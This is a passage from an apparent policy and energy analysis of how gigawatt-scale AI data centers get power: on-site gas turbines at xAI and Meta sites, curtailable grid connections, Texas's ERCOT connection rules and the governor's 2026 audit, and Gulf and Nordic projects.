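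Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials maintained the turbines didn't need permits, although the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long held that such turbines do. In July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent turbines over the objections of community groups. The Greater Memphis Chamber, which supported the project, described them as emergency backup.

The turbines also had trouble keeping up with changes in the computers' power demand. At Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, so the company installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to protect the turbine shafts.

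The Southaven plant that supplies Colossus 2 came under Mississippi's rules instead. The state's environmental regulator agreed in July 2025 that turbines on trailers were "mobile sources" and needed no air permit if they stayed for 12 months or less. A year later the plant had 69 of them, rated at about 1,776 MW in total, according to the inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026).

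In March 2026, after a review of about seven months, the state approved 41 permanent turbines totaling 1.2 GW. Supply problems then delayed some of them, so the regulator let 13 of the temporary turbines stay past their original deadlines. If the company keeps to the agreed schedule, 42 temporary turbines will remain at the start of 2027, and the last will shut down by mid-July. The permanent turbines will then have to supply the site, but their 1.2 GW is less than the 1.5 to 1.7 GW of facility power estimated for Colossus 2, so the site will probably need more turbines or grid power as well.

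The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued in April 2026 over 27 of the turbines, alleging that they could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. At full output, that would be about 0.36 grams per kilowatt-hour, more than three times SemiAnalysis's example rate for well-controlled equipment. Nearby residents have sued separately over the noise.

The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and a Defense Department official all asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown refused on 30 October, ruling that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She found that the state had told xAI its turbines were exempt, but that the state's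 view did not bind the court. The ruling greatly weakens xAI's main defense.

Penalties can reach $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. The turbines can generate at least 495 MW, which could support $5 billion to $6 billion of annual revenue at the cloud companies' rate. Fines alone might therefore not have deterred the company. The NAACP is also seeking an order to switch the turbines off, which would cost the company much more.

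### Meta's off-grid plants in Ohio

Meta turned to on-site power at its data centers in New Albany, outside Columbus, where the local utility had stopped making new agreements with data centers in March 2023. The utility resumed in July 2025 but required new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request for 12 years, whether or not they use it. Meta hired Williams, a pipeline company, to build two 200 MW gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, with no grid connection. Most of Meta's power in the area still comes from the grid.

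Pandey and colleagues list the machines at Socrates South:

| Machine | Number | Size of each |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 250 turbine | 3 | 23 MW |
| Solar Titan 130 turbine | 9 | 16.5 MW |
| Siemens SGT-400 turbine | 3 | 14.3 MW |
| Caterpillar 3520 engine | 15 | 3.1 MW |

All of these machines burn gas, and "Solar" is the manufacturer's name. Together they can produce about 306 MW, so the plant could lose its five largest turbines and still supply 200 MW. The turbines carry the normal load, and the engines can start quickly if a turbine fails. Each of the four models needs its own spare parts and maintenance schedule, which suggests that Williams bought whatever models it could get in time.

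At $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt installed, the spares would bring the plant's cost to about $2,300 to $3,100 for each kilowatt it is meant to deliver. In mid-2026 Thomas expected both plants to be in service by the third quarter of the year.

A 2025 Ohio law made on-site power plants easier to approve by creating a 45-day process with no public notice or hearing. This removes months from the schedule but leaves neighbors fewer chances to object before construction. New Albany is also close to the Utica Shale, a large gas field.

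### Whether on-site power frees a site from the grid

Supporters of on-site power argue that it lets companies build without waiting for the grid. IFP concluded in 2024 that on-site power was the most viable way to build 5 GW clusters in the United States within five years. By mid-2026, four operating sites had shown that it works at a scale of hundreds of megawatts. However, a self-powered site needs fuel, permits, land and often water, which also limit where it can be built.

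Fuel is usually the first constraint. At the rate in the Texas gas contract, a gigawatt of engines burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. A pipeline near the site may have no spare capacity, or its owner may offer only interruptible service, which it can cut when demand is high.

New pipelines are generally quicker to build than power lines. A 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana, which will supply the utility plants for Meta's Hyperion campus, should take 19 months from its federal application to its first gas. In Texas, developers need only the state's approval for most of the work, and some are building the pipelines themselves. One of these developers has budgeted $120 million for 31 miles of pipeline. But a private pipeline company there can't force landowners to sell, so a single refusal can require a new route.

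Air permits depend on how much of each pollutant a plant could emit if it ran at full power all year. Above 250 tons a year, a plant of simple gas turbines needs a full federal review, which includes air-quality modeling and public comment. The law gives regulators a year to decide once the application is complete. At 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, a plant reaches 250 tons at about 259 MW, and a one-gigawatt plant would emit about 970 tons. The threshold is only 25 tons in Dallas and Houston, which have poor air quality. A plant with the same emission rate would reach it at about 26 MW, and the developer would also have to pay for emissions cuts elsewhere in the area.

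Project Jupiter in New Mexico, an Oracle campus for OpenAI, has had problems with both fuel and permits. In November 2025 the developer applied to build two separate gas plants, each with a promised NOx limit just under the 250-ton threshold. Regulators objected that limits so close to the threshold were unenforceable. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April and switched to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year.

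The delays continued under the new design. The state's supreme court halted the permit proceeding in August 2026 and refused in September to let it resume. Fuel cells also need gas, but the pipeline missed its August deadline, and regulators had not yet approved its route. Holbrook and colleagues estimated in September that the first gas would arrive in April or May 2027, with full supply in mid-2028. That wait is at least as long as many of the grid delays that on-site power is meant to avoid.

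Water use varies greatly with the equipment. Radiator-cooled engines need very little, but 55 of the 69 temporary turbines at Southaven rely on purified water to reduce NOx. Land is rarely a problem for gas plants in rural areas, although noise can make a site near houses unpopular. On-site plants also need transformers and switchgear, which are in short supply for utilities too.

These constraints help explain why self-powered sites have clustered. Five states, led by Texas by a wide margin, have 83 percent of the planned capacity in Cleanview's survey, which Thomas attributes to nearby gas and permissive regulation. On-site power has given developers more choice of sites within gas-producing regions, but there is little evidence that it lets them build a gigawatt-scale cluster anywhere they want.

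Many developers still want a grid connection eventually. In Bowling Green, Ohio, Williams is building another off-grid plant for Meta, with a capacity of 350 MW, under a ten-year contract. The site is within a few hundred feet of a large utility substation, and Meta has told local officials it will pay for new substations and transmission lines.

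## Connecting sooner by agreeing to be cut back

A developer can shorten the wait for a grid connection without building a power plant by agreeing to use less electricity when the grid is strained. A utility serves a firm connection at all times except in emergencies, so it must first finish every grid upgrade needed for the most strained hours of the year. With a non-firm connection, the site starts drawing power before those upgrades are finished, and the grid operator may reduce its supply during the strained hours, which is called curtailment.

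Texas already connects power plants on similar terms. Under its "connect and manage" system, a new plant can connect before the wider network can carry its full output, and ERCOT limits that output when lines are full (Rhodes and Weber, 2026, *The Texas Flex*). Most other American grid operators finish the network upgrades before connecting a plant.

A curtailed data center loses computing time, which is worth far more than the electricity sales a curtailed power plant loses, but accepting curtailment can still be worthwhile. At the cloud companies' rate of about $10 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt, losing 0.25 percent of a year's electricity, or 22 hours at full power, would cost about $25 million, while waiting a year for a firm connection would cost the full $10 billion.

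### How much demand fits under the peak

Suppose a region can serve 100 GW, and its demand peaks at 99 GW before any new data centers arrive. Only 1 GW of new firm load fits. But demand is that high for only a few hours a year. The invented figures below show what happens if 5 GW of data centers run constantly and give way whenever total demand would pass 100 GW:

| Existing demand | Hours a year | Cut needed | Energy lost |
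|---|---|---|---|
| 99 GW | 10 | 4 GW | 40 GWh |
| 97 GW | 30 | 2 GW | 60 GWh |
| 96 GW | 60 | 1 GW | 60 GWh |
| 95 GW or less | 8,660 | None | 0 |

The data centers lose 160 GWh of the 43,800 GWh they could use in a year, or 0.37 percent. They face cuts in 100 hours, but in 60 of those they give up only a fifth of their power. With 4 GW of data centers, the loss would be 0.17 percent. The fifth gigawatt more than doubles the share lost because it causes cuts in hours when 4 GW could run in full.

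A non-firm connection can also make more use of transmission lines. Under the N−1 rule, two 600 MW lines can supply only 600 MW of firm power, but a non-firm 1,000 MW cluster could draw its full power while both lines were working if it reliably dropped to 600 MW when one failed. The cluster might have only minutes to reduce its load before the other line overheated, whereas operators can usually forecast a hot afternoon's peak a day ahead.

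### The Duke estimate and the missing power lines

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), the Duke University study that found room for 76 GW on American grids, applied the same reasoning to real demand. It used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions that cover about 95 percent of the country's peak. The researchers assumed that each region could serve the highest summer and winter demand it had met in those years. They then added a constant new load, counted everything above the seasonal limit as curtailment, and raised the load until the average curtailment reached a chosen share of the new load's maximum annual use.

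| Share of energy cut | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

In 88 percent of the hours when power was cut, the new load could keep at least half its power. With cuts of 0.5 percent, PJM had room for 18 GW of new load and Texas for 10 GW.

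Besides transmission limits, the study left out how quickly power plants can change their output. Its rates are nine-year averages, but a developer also has to plan for the worst year. On the other hand, the researchers note that they didn't count the reserves grids keep above their highest past demand. Those reserves are little help in PJM, where they are now below target.

Kim, Dong and Xie (2026) did include transmission lines in *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center*. They placed one large data center at different points on a synthetic 2,000-node model of the Texas grid and simulated the failure of single lines and generators. A location passed if a simulation of the power market worked and the grid coped with at least 95 percent of the failures, which is a looser test than the N−1 rule.

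A firm 1 GW site passed at 193 locations. If the site cut its demand in four late-afternoon and evening hours, it passed at 226, or at 210 if it made up the lost work later. A 2 GW site passed at 57 locations if firm, 68 with the cuts, and 69 if it also made up the work. Flexibility therefore added 9 to 21 percent more locations, while doubling the size of a firm site removed about 70 percent of them. This benefit is much smaller than the Duke totals might suggest. However, the simulated cuts were only 15 to 20 percent deep and came at fixed hours, so deeper cuts when a line was full might open up more sites.

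### Simulating a gigawatt site

*Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (Lu and Xu, 2026) simulates how one non-firm site might operate on a standard 39-node test grid, using demand and price data from Australia. The site has a 200 MW battery that stores 300 MWh, and 1,100 MW of IT power: 550 MW for training frontier models, 220 MW for smaller batch jobs that can wait, and 330 MW for inference.

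Every 15 minutes the site requests an amount of power, and the grid operator grants the request or trims it. The site can't see how full the lines are, so its software learns from repeated simulations when the operator is likely to trim. Lu and Xu compared this software with two simpler strategies:

| Strategy | Share of periods with a cut | Frontier training completed | Batch work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
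| Fixed safety margin | 9.1% | 89.4% | 90.8% |
| Simple rule that follows demand | 3.9% | 94.6% | 88.3% |
| Learned strategy | 2.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% |

The fall from 9.1 to 2.8 percent overstates the software's benefit because it counts only cuts that the operator imposed. The software avoided many of these by requesting less power in advance. Its requests averaged 970 MW when demand on the grid was high and 1,063 MW when demand was low, while the operator's cuts averaged only about 2 MW in the high-demand periods. The simple rule also achieved most of the reduction. The 98.1 percent of frontier training is better evidence because it reflects both the operator's cuts and the software's reductions in its own requests.

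The 2.8 percent figure is not a forecast for a real site, because Lu and Xu reduced line capacity to 78 percent of normal so that cuts would occur about 3 percent of the time. When they made other customers' demand less predictable, the figure rose to 10 percent, and batch work fell roughly 10 to 15 percent behind schedule.

*Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much data center capacity a 118-node test grid could host at three locations. With a fixed workload, the limit was 4,635 MW. It rose by 21 percent if the sites could delay batch work for up to six hours, and by 5 percent if they could instead pass users' requests to one another. With both options, it rose by 34 percent to 6,232 MW. The combined gain exceeded the sum of the two separate gains because work could move to whichever site and hour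 had room.

These results depend on generous assumptions. Wu and colleagues assumed that 20 percent of the work could wait and another 40 percent could move between sites. In their model, a single planner ran all three sites and the power plants, with perfect knowledge of the year's demand and weather. The workload records came from a French physics computing center, whose jobs may be much easier to delay than a frontier training run. Lu and Xu assumed that chips could slow down or speed up with no loss beyond the missed computation. Neither model included line failures or a rival company's data center competing for the same spare hours.

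### Trials on running computers

In Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI reduced the power of a 256-GPU cluster by 25 percent for three hours of peak demand. Lu and Xu report that the jobs still met their service guarantees. At 1,740 watts of IT power per chip, a cluster of that size draws less than half a megawatt, so a gigawatt site would be more than 2,000 times as large.

Lu and Xu also cite a demonstration at Aurora, a 96 MW site developed by Nvidia, EPRI, PJM and the data center company Digital Realty. Aurora adjusted its demand in real time as the grid operator changed the site's limit. The scale is much more realistic, but they give no figures for the depth or length of the cuts, or for their effect on the computing work.

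Other kinds of computing have a longer record of cutting demand. Google has postponed non-urgent tasks during grid emergencies in parts of the United States, Europe and Taiwan, according to Norris and colleagues. They also describe a Bitcoin miner in Texas that at times cut its demand by 95 percent, and in one month earned more from such cuts than from mining. Energy Connects' *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* describes similar cuts during a storm in January 2026. Bitcoin mines are weak evidence that AI clusters can do the same, however, because mines can stop and restart with almost no loss of work.

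### ERCOT's two arrangements

Batch Zero in Texas has two options for connecting sooner. One, which ERCOT calls a withdrawal-limited private use network, is for sites with their own generation. The site accepts a cap on the power it can take from the grid, and ERCOT counts the on-site generation toward the rest of the site's needs. For example, a 1,000 MW data center with 800 MW of generation might accept a cap of 200 MW and need transmission capacity for only that amount. If a 100 MW generator failed while the site was at its cap, the site would have to start a spare or cut 100 MW of computing.

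The cap can't take effect instantly, so when an on-site generator fails, the grid supplies the missing power until the site reacts. The engineering consultancy 1898 & Co. warns in *Dynamic Limits of Net Zero Large Load Interconnection in ERCOT’s Batch Zero* that even self-sufficient sites rely on the grid during disturbances. Planners still have to check that the local network can handle the sudden flow.

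The other option, a provisional controllable load resource, is for sites that let ERCOT turn down their demand. The system that sets power plants' output also sends instructions to the data center when nearby lines fill up. Sharma Frank (2026), a consultant who promoted the idea, says in *Flexible Loads in ERCOT = Provisional CLRs* that the system calls on generators before it calls on these data centers. A site can respond by using batteries or backup generators to keep its chips running.

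A developer's Batch Zero schedule might allow 200 MW in 2028, 500 MW in 2030 and 1,000 MW in 2032. As a controllable load, the site could run at 700 MW for most of 2028 and drop toward 200 MW when the lines were full. ERCOT sets an end date for each site, after which the site can become a firm customer. A developer can give up controllable-load status earlier with 120 days' notice, but its demand must then stay within the amounts in the study, according to a registration form from ERCOT (2026).

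The rules for capped sites took effect on 11 July 2026. The rules for controllable loads have no operating record yet because they cannot take effect until new software is ready, which ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) estimated would take 8 to 12 months.

Both options are meant to relieve transmission lines. They don't solve a statewide shortage of power plants, which Texas addresses through a separate law, Senate Bill 6. ERCOT is building a system to order emergency cuts under that law, according to *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026). The system will first cover certain data centers that share a site with a power plant, and later add large users with backup generation for at least half their demand. For now, ERCOT has to send emergency requests through a data center's utility. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, wants the law to allow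 direct contact.

### Doubts about wide adoption

A non-firm connection is harder to finance than a firm one because nobody can predict exactly how often power will be cut. When PJM consulted on a non-guaranteed service, four governors worried that it was too unpredictable to be a permanent solution, according to Value the Markets' *US electric grids under pressure from energy-hungry data centers are changing strategy*. Consumer advocates said it wouldn't lower bills and wanted data centers to supply their own power. Federal regulators have since rejected most of PJM's plan for curtailing new data centers. ERCOT's controllable option avoids some of these objections because it is voluntary and has an end date. Google also voluntarily made a deal with an Indiana utility, but the terms are largely secret, so other developers can learn little from it.

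Data centers may also be unable to postpone enough of their computing. Norris and colleagues cite an EPRI estimate that inference uses 60 percent of a model's annual energy and training 30 percent, and inference is hard to postpone because users expect immediate answers. Batteries and backup generators can cover brief cuts in grid power without slowing the chips. But the battery in Lu and Xu's simulation would last less than an hour and a half at full power, and pollution rules often restrict diesel generators.

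Utilities could also offer flexible connections that save little time. Rhodes and Weber found that many grid operators already have a similar option for power plants, but that some still require long studies and expensive upgrades. They think other regions can copy parts of the Texas approach, though Texas has the advantage of a grid almost entirely under state control.

The spare hours will run out if many developers sign up. The Duke researchers found that Texas had room for only 14.7 GW of new load with cuts of 1 percent. About 205 GW was eligible for Batch Zero in July. If a tenth of that connected as flexible load and Texas added no power plants, the cuts would exceed 1 percent, even before counting limits on local lines.

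## What makes a region energy-rich, tested on Texas

Developers often describe Texas as energy-rich. The term can refer to any of four advantages:

- cheap energy, from local fuel or from strong wind and sun
- spare generation, meaning power plants that can serve more customers when supply is tightest
- spare line capacity in the places where developers want to build
- quick permission from the authorities that approve connections, power plants and buildings

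A region can have some of these without the others, and energy is sometimes cheap because the lines are full. For example, a hypothetical area might have 3,000 MW of wind farms, 500 MW of local demand and two 1,000 MW lines to the rest of the grid. Under the N−1 rule, the lines can reliably carry only 1,000 MW in either direction. On a windy night the area has 2,500 MW to export, so 1,500 MW is wasted and the local price falls to almost nothing. A 1,000 MW data center could use most of the wasted power, but on a still evening the area would need to import 1,500 MW, 500 MW more than the lines can reliably carry.

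### Energy, power plants and lines in Texas

Texas produces more natural gas and more wind power than any other state, and it gets a lot of sun. In West Texas, oil wells produce gas as a by-product and the pipelines out are often full, so producers have at times paid buyers to take it. But cheap gas is only a small advantage for an AI cluster. If gas prices fall by $1 per million British thermal units, a gigawatt of gas engines costs about $75 million less a year to run, which is less than 1 percent of the $10 billion a year that cloud companies earn from a gigawatt.

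Spare generation is harder to judge, partly because Texas has no capacity auction like PJM's. Texas plants earn money mainly by selling electricity and short-term reserves, at prices that can reach $5,000 per megawatt-hour in a shortage. A plant selling at that price for about 24 hours a year would earn as much per megawatt as it would from a year of PJM capacity payments at the capped auction price. Investors can build as soon as they expect high prices, and they have added solar and batteries very quickly, but nobody has to buy enough capacity to meet a fixed reserve target.

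A winter storm in February 2021 showed that cheap fuel does not guarantee reliable power. The cold froze gas wells, pipelines and power plants, and ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off millions of homes, some for days. More than 200 people died. The state has since required plants to prepare for cold weather. The grid's record peak demand still dates from 10 August 2023, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), so the grid has not yet served anything close to the demand developers now propose.

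Texas once had plenty of spare transmission capacity. By early 2014, companies had built about 3,600 miles of lines to carry wind power from the west of the state to its cities, and regulators spread the cost of roughly $7 billion across all customers. Wind farms, solar farms and oilfields have since used up much of that capacity. In April 2025, the utility commission chose 765,000-volt lines, more than twice the previous maximum voltage in Texas, for the western oil region. ERCOT's board approved more for the rest of the state that December, but the earliest of the new lines are not due until around 2030.

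### Why permission was quick

The ERCOT grid lies entirely within one state, so the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission does not control its electricity rates or connection rules. The Public Utility Commission of Texas can therefore change those rules without federal approval or agreement among several states. Texas also has a standard air permit for gas plants that stay below the federal pollution thresholds. The permit's conditions are set in advance, so regulators don't have to write a separate permit for each plant. Counties have almost no power over land use, so a developer who builds outside city limits may need few local approvals.

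Texas also exempts qualifying data centers from its sales tax under House Bill 1223, which the legislature passed in 2013 (ABC13 Houston, *Texas Senate Committee members review law on tax breaks for data centers*, 2026). To qualify, a company has to spend at least $200 million over five years and create 20 jobs. A gigawatt of facility power needs about $20.5 billion of computing hardware, so at the state's 6.25 percent rate, the exemption saves about $1.3 billion on the first set of chips.

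The tax break is large, but chips with a five-year life would lose about as much value by sitting idle for four months. So permission to connect quickly has probably done more than the tax break to attract the largest sites.

### Abilene

The Stargate site in Abilene, about 150 miles west of Fort Worth, had all four advantages. Lancium, a Texas energy company, announced plans for the land in 2021, while looking for places where bitcoin miners could use cheap wind power. Crusoe, the data center developer, began building there in June 2024. In January 2025 the site became the first in Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. Oracle rents the buildings and installs the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

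The first two of eight buildings were running by September 2025, about 15 months after construction began. The site's 824 MW of IT power averages 103 MW per building. At a peak PUE of 1.4, total facility power is 1,154 MW. A photograph in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) shows crews still building parts of the site on 26 August 2026.

Crusoe also has a permit for a gas plant of about 360 MW on the site, which it describes as backup. The plant could supply less than a third of the full load, so Abilene depends on its grid connection for the rest. Lancium had started work on that connection years before the rush. A company building a similar site today would find the same wind and gas nearby, but it would compete with hundreds of other projects for power lines.

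### Senate Bill 6 and the September rules

The rush led the legislature to pass Senate Bill 6, which Abbott signed in June 2025. It applies to new users of 75 MW or more, and its main purposes are to discourage speculative requests and to protect other customers in an emergency. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, calls it the foundation for the stricter oversight that followed. Under the law, a large user must:

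- pay a study fee of at least $100,000, show that it controls its site and post financial security
- tell the utility about any similar request it has made elsewhere in Texas
- disclose its backup generators, which ERCOT can order it to use when the grid is close to running short
- have equipment that lets the utility disconnect it in an emergency, if it connects after 2025

The law also requires the commission's approval before a data center takes over the output of a power plant that existed before September 2025. Vegas told legislators that the purpose is to keep such plants available to everyone else in an emergency. A developer that builds a new plant doesn't need this approval, which makes sense because a new plant doesn't take capacity away from other customers.

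The commission adopted detailed connection standards on 18 September 2026 that are looser than its March draft. DiGangi reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to reach each stage of energization.

The draft would also have made withdrawal expensive. According to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer who dropped out would have paid the utility's costs and recovered only 20 percent of the remaining security. If a gigawatt project had posted $50 million and the utility had spent $10 million on it, the developer would have got back $8 million. The firm thought the commission might allow larger refunds because the state wanted weak projects to leave the queue. A heavy penalty discourages frivolous requests, but it also gives developers who have already paid a reason to stay in the queue.

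### The order of 3 August 2026

By the summer, many Texans had turned against data centers because of their effect on bills, water and neighborhoods. On 10 June, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to make data centers pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026).

Abbott (2026) went much further eight weeks later, in a letter dated 3 August. He told the commission and ERCOT to verify and audit every data center in the connection process before approving any more, and to refuse any project that failed. He said that 474 GW of requests could endanger the grid. He also complained that some data centers had not answered a state survey about their water and power use. The Texas Tribune reported that the commission had notified 377 companies and received 28 responses.

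The same day, ERCOT called off the Batch Zero project classification due on 7 August, according to its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). ERCOT also paused the Batch Zero study and stopped giving large data centers and cryptocurrency mines permission to start drawing power. According to an ERCOT presentation (2026), 17 sites had completed every step except that final approval and were due to start by the end of the year. Their demand would reach 6,608 MW over five years.

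On 4 August, Texas had the same gas, wind, power plants and lines as two days earlier, but a company with a finished building and a working substation could not switch on its computers. Permission is therefore the least durable of the four advantages. An official can withdraw or restore it in a day, while a line takes years to build and then lasts for decades. Central control made Texas quick to approve projects, but it also made them easy to stop, because one letter applied to nearly the whole grid.

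Local governments had been much less effective. The Texas Tribune reports that Hood County twice rejected a moratorium after a state senator warned that it had no legal authority to impose one. Hill County approved the state's first moratorium in May and dropped it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to adopt one.

### What the audit asked and who could proceed

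Abbott wanted each data center project to report:

- all the tax breaks, grants and other public money it receives or expects
- how much electricity it will use over a year and at its peak, and what progress it has made on generating its own
- how much water it will use, where the water will come from and how it will cool its computers
- what it will do about noise, light, traffic and emergencies, and how far it will stand from its neighbors
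- who owns and controls it

He justified the order mainly on the grounds of grid stability, but only the electricity questions bear directly on that. The other questions reflect earlier complaints from residents and legislators. A site with excellent power arrangements can therefore still be delayed by its water supply or tax breaks.

The order did not stop everyone:

| Type of site | Position after 3 August |
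|---|---|
| Data center or cryptocurrency mine of 75 MW or more on the ERCOT grid | No approval to start until ERCOT finishes checking eligibility |
| Data center or cryptocurrency mine of 25 to 75 MW | Can connect, but must answer the community questions |
| Large factory or other large user | Can connect |
| Data center with no grid connection | Probably outside the order |
| Data center in a county outside ERCOT | Probably outside the order |

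ERCOT counted 157 medium-sized data centers and mines, totaling about 8,766 MW, that could continue connecting despite the pause. Foley & Lardner had read Abbott's letter more broadly, as covering data centers of every size. The firm also identified about 50 counties outside the ERCOT region, including El Paso. Meta's El Paso site falls outside the order because it is outside that region and will start without a grid connection.

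The exemption for off-grid sites gives developers another reason to build gas plants, because these sites do not need ERCOT's approval to start and cannot be delayed by a change in connection policy.

### The audit and its delays

ERCOT divided the work into two reviews. The first checks whether Batch Zero projects are as advanced as their developers declared. To qualify as base load, many developers had signed statements that they had ordered the equipment with the longest lead times, hired contractors and found a customer for the computing. ERCOT can now ask for purchase orders, contracts and bank statements, and can inspect sites due to start before April 2027. A project will lose its place in Batch Zero if it fails the review or its developer doesn't reply.

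The second review collects answers to the governor's questions. ERCOT published its questionnaire on 18 September (Weber, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, 2026). ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) puts the scope at 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of demand. ERCOT is due to file a report on each review on 10 December, before the commission meets on 17 December.

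Lawyers and politicians disagree about how much the order changed. The law firm Gibson Dunn says in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order was not a moratorium on development, and points out that ERCOT had always planned to verify the developers' statements. The order moved that check ahead of the classification and added the community questions. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle" and wanted new laws instead. Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's opponent in the November election, noted that he had set no minimum length for the pause.

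Both views are reasonable for a project that won't open until 2029, since its developer can keep buying land and equipment during the audit. For the 17 sites that were ready to start, the order was effectively a moratorium. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that no large data center would get approval until after the election.

The delay will continue after the audit ends. ERCOT had promised the results of the Batch Zero study by 9 April 2027, but Utility Dive (2026) reported that its general counsel, Chad Seely, told the commission in August that ERCOT would miss that date. He could not give a new one. The pause has also delayed ERCOT's long-term demand forecast. Because that forecast influences which lines utilities build, the pause could affect projects well beyond Batch Zero.

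ERCOT runs a stability study every quarter, and a large site must be included in the study for its planned start date before it can start. Six sites totaling 1,959 MW needed the August study to start in early 2027, and up to 17 more, totaling 6,874 MW, needed the November study to start that spring. ERCOT asked the commission to let them into the studies before their final classification, because otherwise they could have missed their start dates even if they passed the audit.

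Some delays have causes other than the order. ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the dynamic models that developers must submit, and only about 18 percent were acceptable the first time. It asked for extra time to tell developers about the errors, partly because the models arrived in so many different forms.

The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about $300 million per gigawatt, or half the value that buildings and electrical equipment would lose in an idle year under the earlier assumptions. The estimate is rough because BNEF made it within three days of the order, before ERCOT had said how long the audit would take.

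### What the 2027 legislature may change

The Texas legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027. Thomas Gleeson, the commission's chairman, has told Abbott that regulators need more legal authority over the industry. Abbott has called for water-efficient cooling, noise rules, reports on water and electricity use, and an end to "outdated tax incentives", according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules*. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, a Jefferies analyst, warned in August that the session could delay projects further.

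The sales tax exemption is an obvious target. Axios reports that it cost the state $14.6 million in 2014–15 and could cost about $3.3 billion in 2028–29. *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) found that it would soon be the most expensive exemption of its kind in the country. Oversight has been limited. *Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break* (Cobler, 2026) reports that by July the state had audited only 20 of the 138 qualifying data centers and had found six out of compliance.

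In November, Senator Joan Huffman filed a bill to repeal the tax exemptions and called the loss of revenue unsustainable (KRIS 6 News, *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions*, 2026). Defenders of the industry can point to a study projecting that data centers will pay $5.1 billion a year in local taxes by 2028, though they would keep billions more through tax breaks (Cobler, *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue*, 2026).

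Repealing the tax exemption would add about $1.3 billion to the cost of filling a gigawatt site with chips. That might push some projects to states that still offer an exemption, especially projects that have not yet bought land. A developer with a firm connection date in Texas would probably lose more money by moving than by paying the tax, because it would have to join another connection queue.

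## The Gulf states and the Nordic countries

Developers looking for large amounts of power outside the United States have made some of their biggest plans in the Gulf states and the Nordic countries. The Gulf has gas, sun and state money, while the Nordic countries have hydropower, wind, nuclear plants and cold air. Using a global siting model, Qu, Shi and colleagues found that both regions, along with Canada, are good places for new data centers (*Moving bits instead of watts*, 2026).

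Like Texas, both regions have cheap energy, but developers face different obstacles in each. A Gulf government can order power plants and transmission lines for a project it favors, but the AI chips need a US export license. Nordic sites have not needed such licenses, but they compete for grid capacity that operators have largely promised to others.

Neither region had a gigawatt-scale cluster running by the fall of 2026. Viseth (2026), in *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet*, counted only five data centers of that size in the world in June, all in the United States. The main projects stood as follows:

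| Project | Planned | Under construction | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 MW | 1,000 MW | First 200 MW due in 2026 |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | 1,500 MW | 100 MW | None |
| Humain, Riyadh | 100–200 MW | None (out to tender) | None |
| Nscale, Narvik, Norway | 230 MW | 100 MW | None |
| Nscale, Hemnes, Norway | Up to 1,000 MW | None | None |

### Gas, sun, rivers and cold air

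The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia generate most of their electricity from fossil fuels, mainly natural gas, but solar power there is very cheap. In 2020 the developers of a 2 GW solar plant at Al Dhafra, outside Abu Dhabi, agreed to sell its output for about $13 per megawatt-hour, compared with the $60 assumed earlier for American grid power.

That price is for power supplied only while the sun shines. In January 2025 two Emirati state companies, Masdar and EWEC, announced a project to supply a steady gigawatt from 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries. They expected it to cost about $6 billion and to start in 2027. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gas plant serving an off-grid site with 1 GW of IT power would cost about $5 billion, so the solar project would cost about $1 billion more to build but need no fuel. Running the whole Abu Dhabi campus this way would take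 at least five such projects.

The UAE also has a 5.6 GW nuclear plant at Barakah, which supplies about a quarter of its electricity. The official plan for the campus combines nuclear, solar and gas power. But other customers already use Barakah's output, so they will need replacement power for whatever goes to the campus, most likely from gas.

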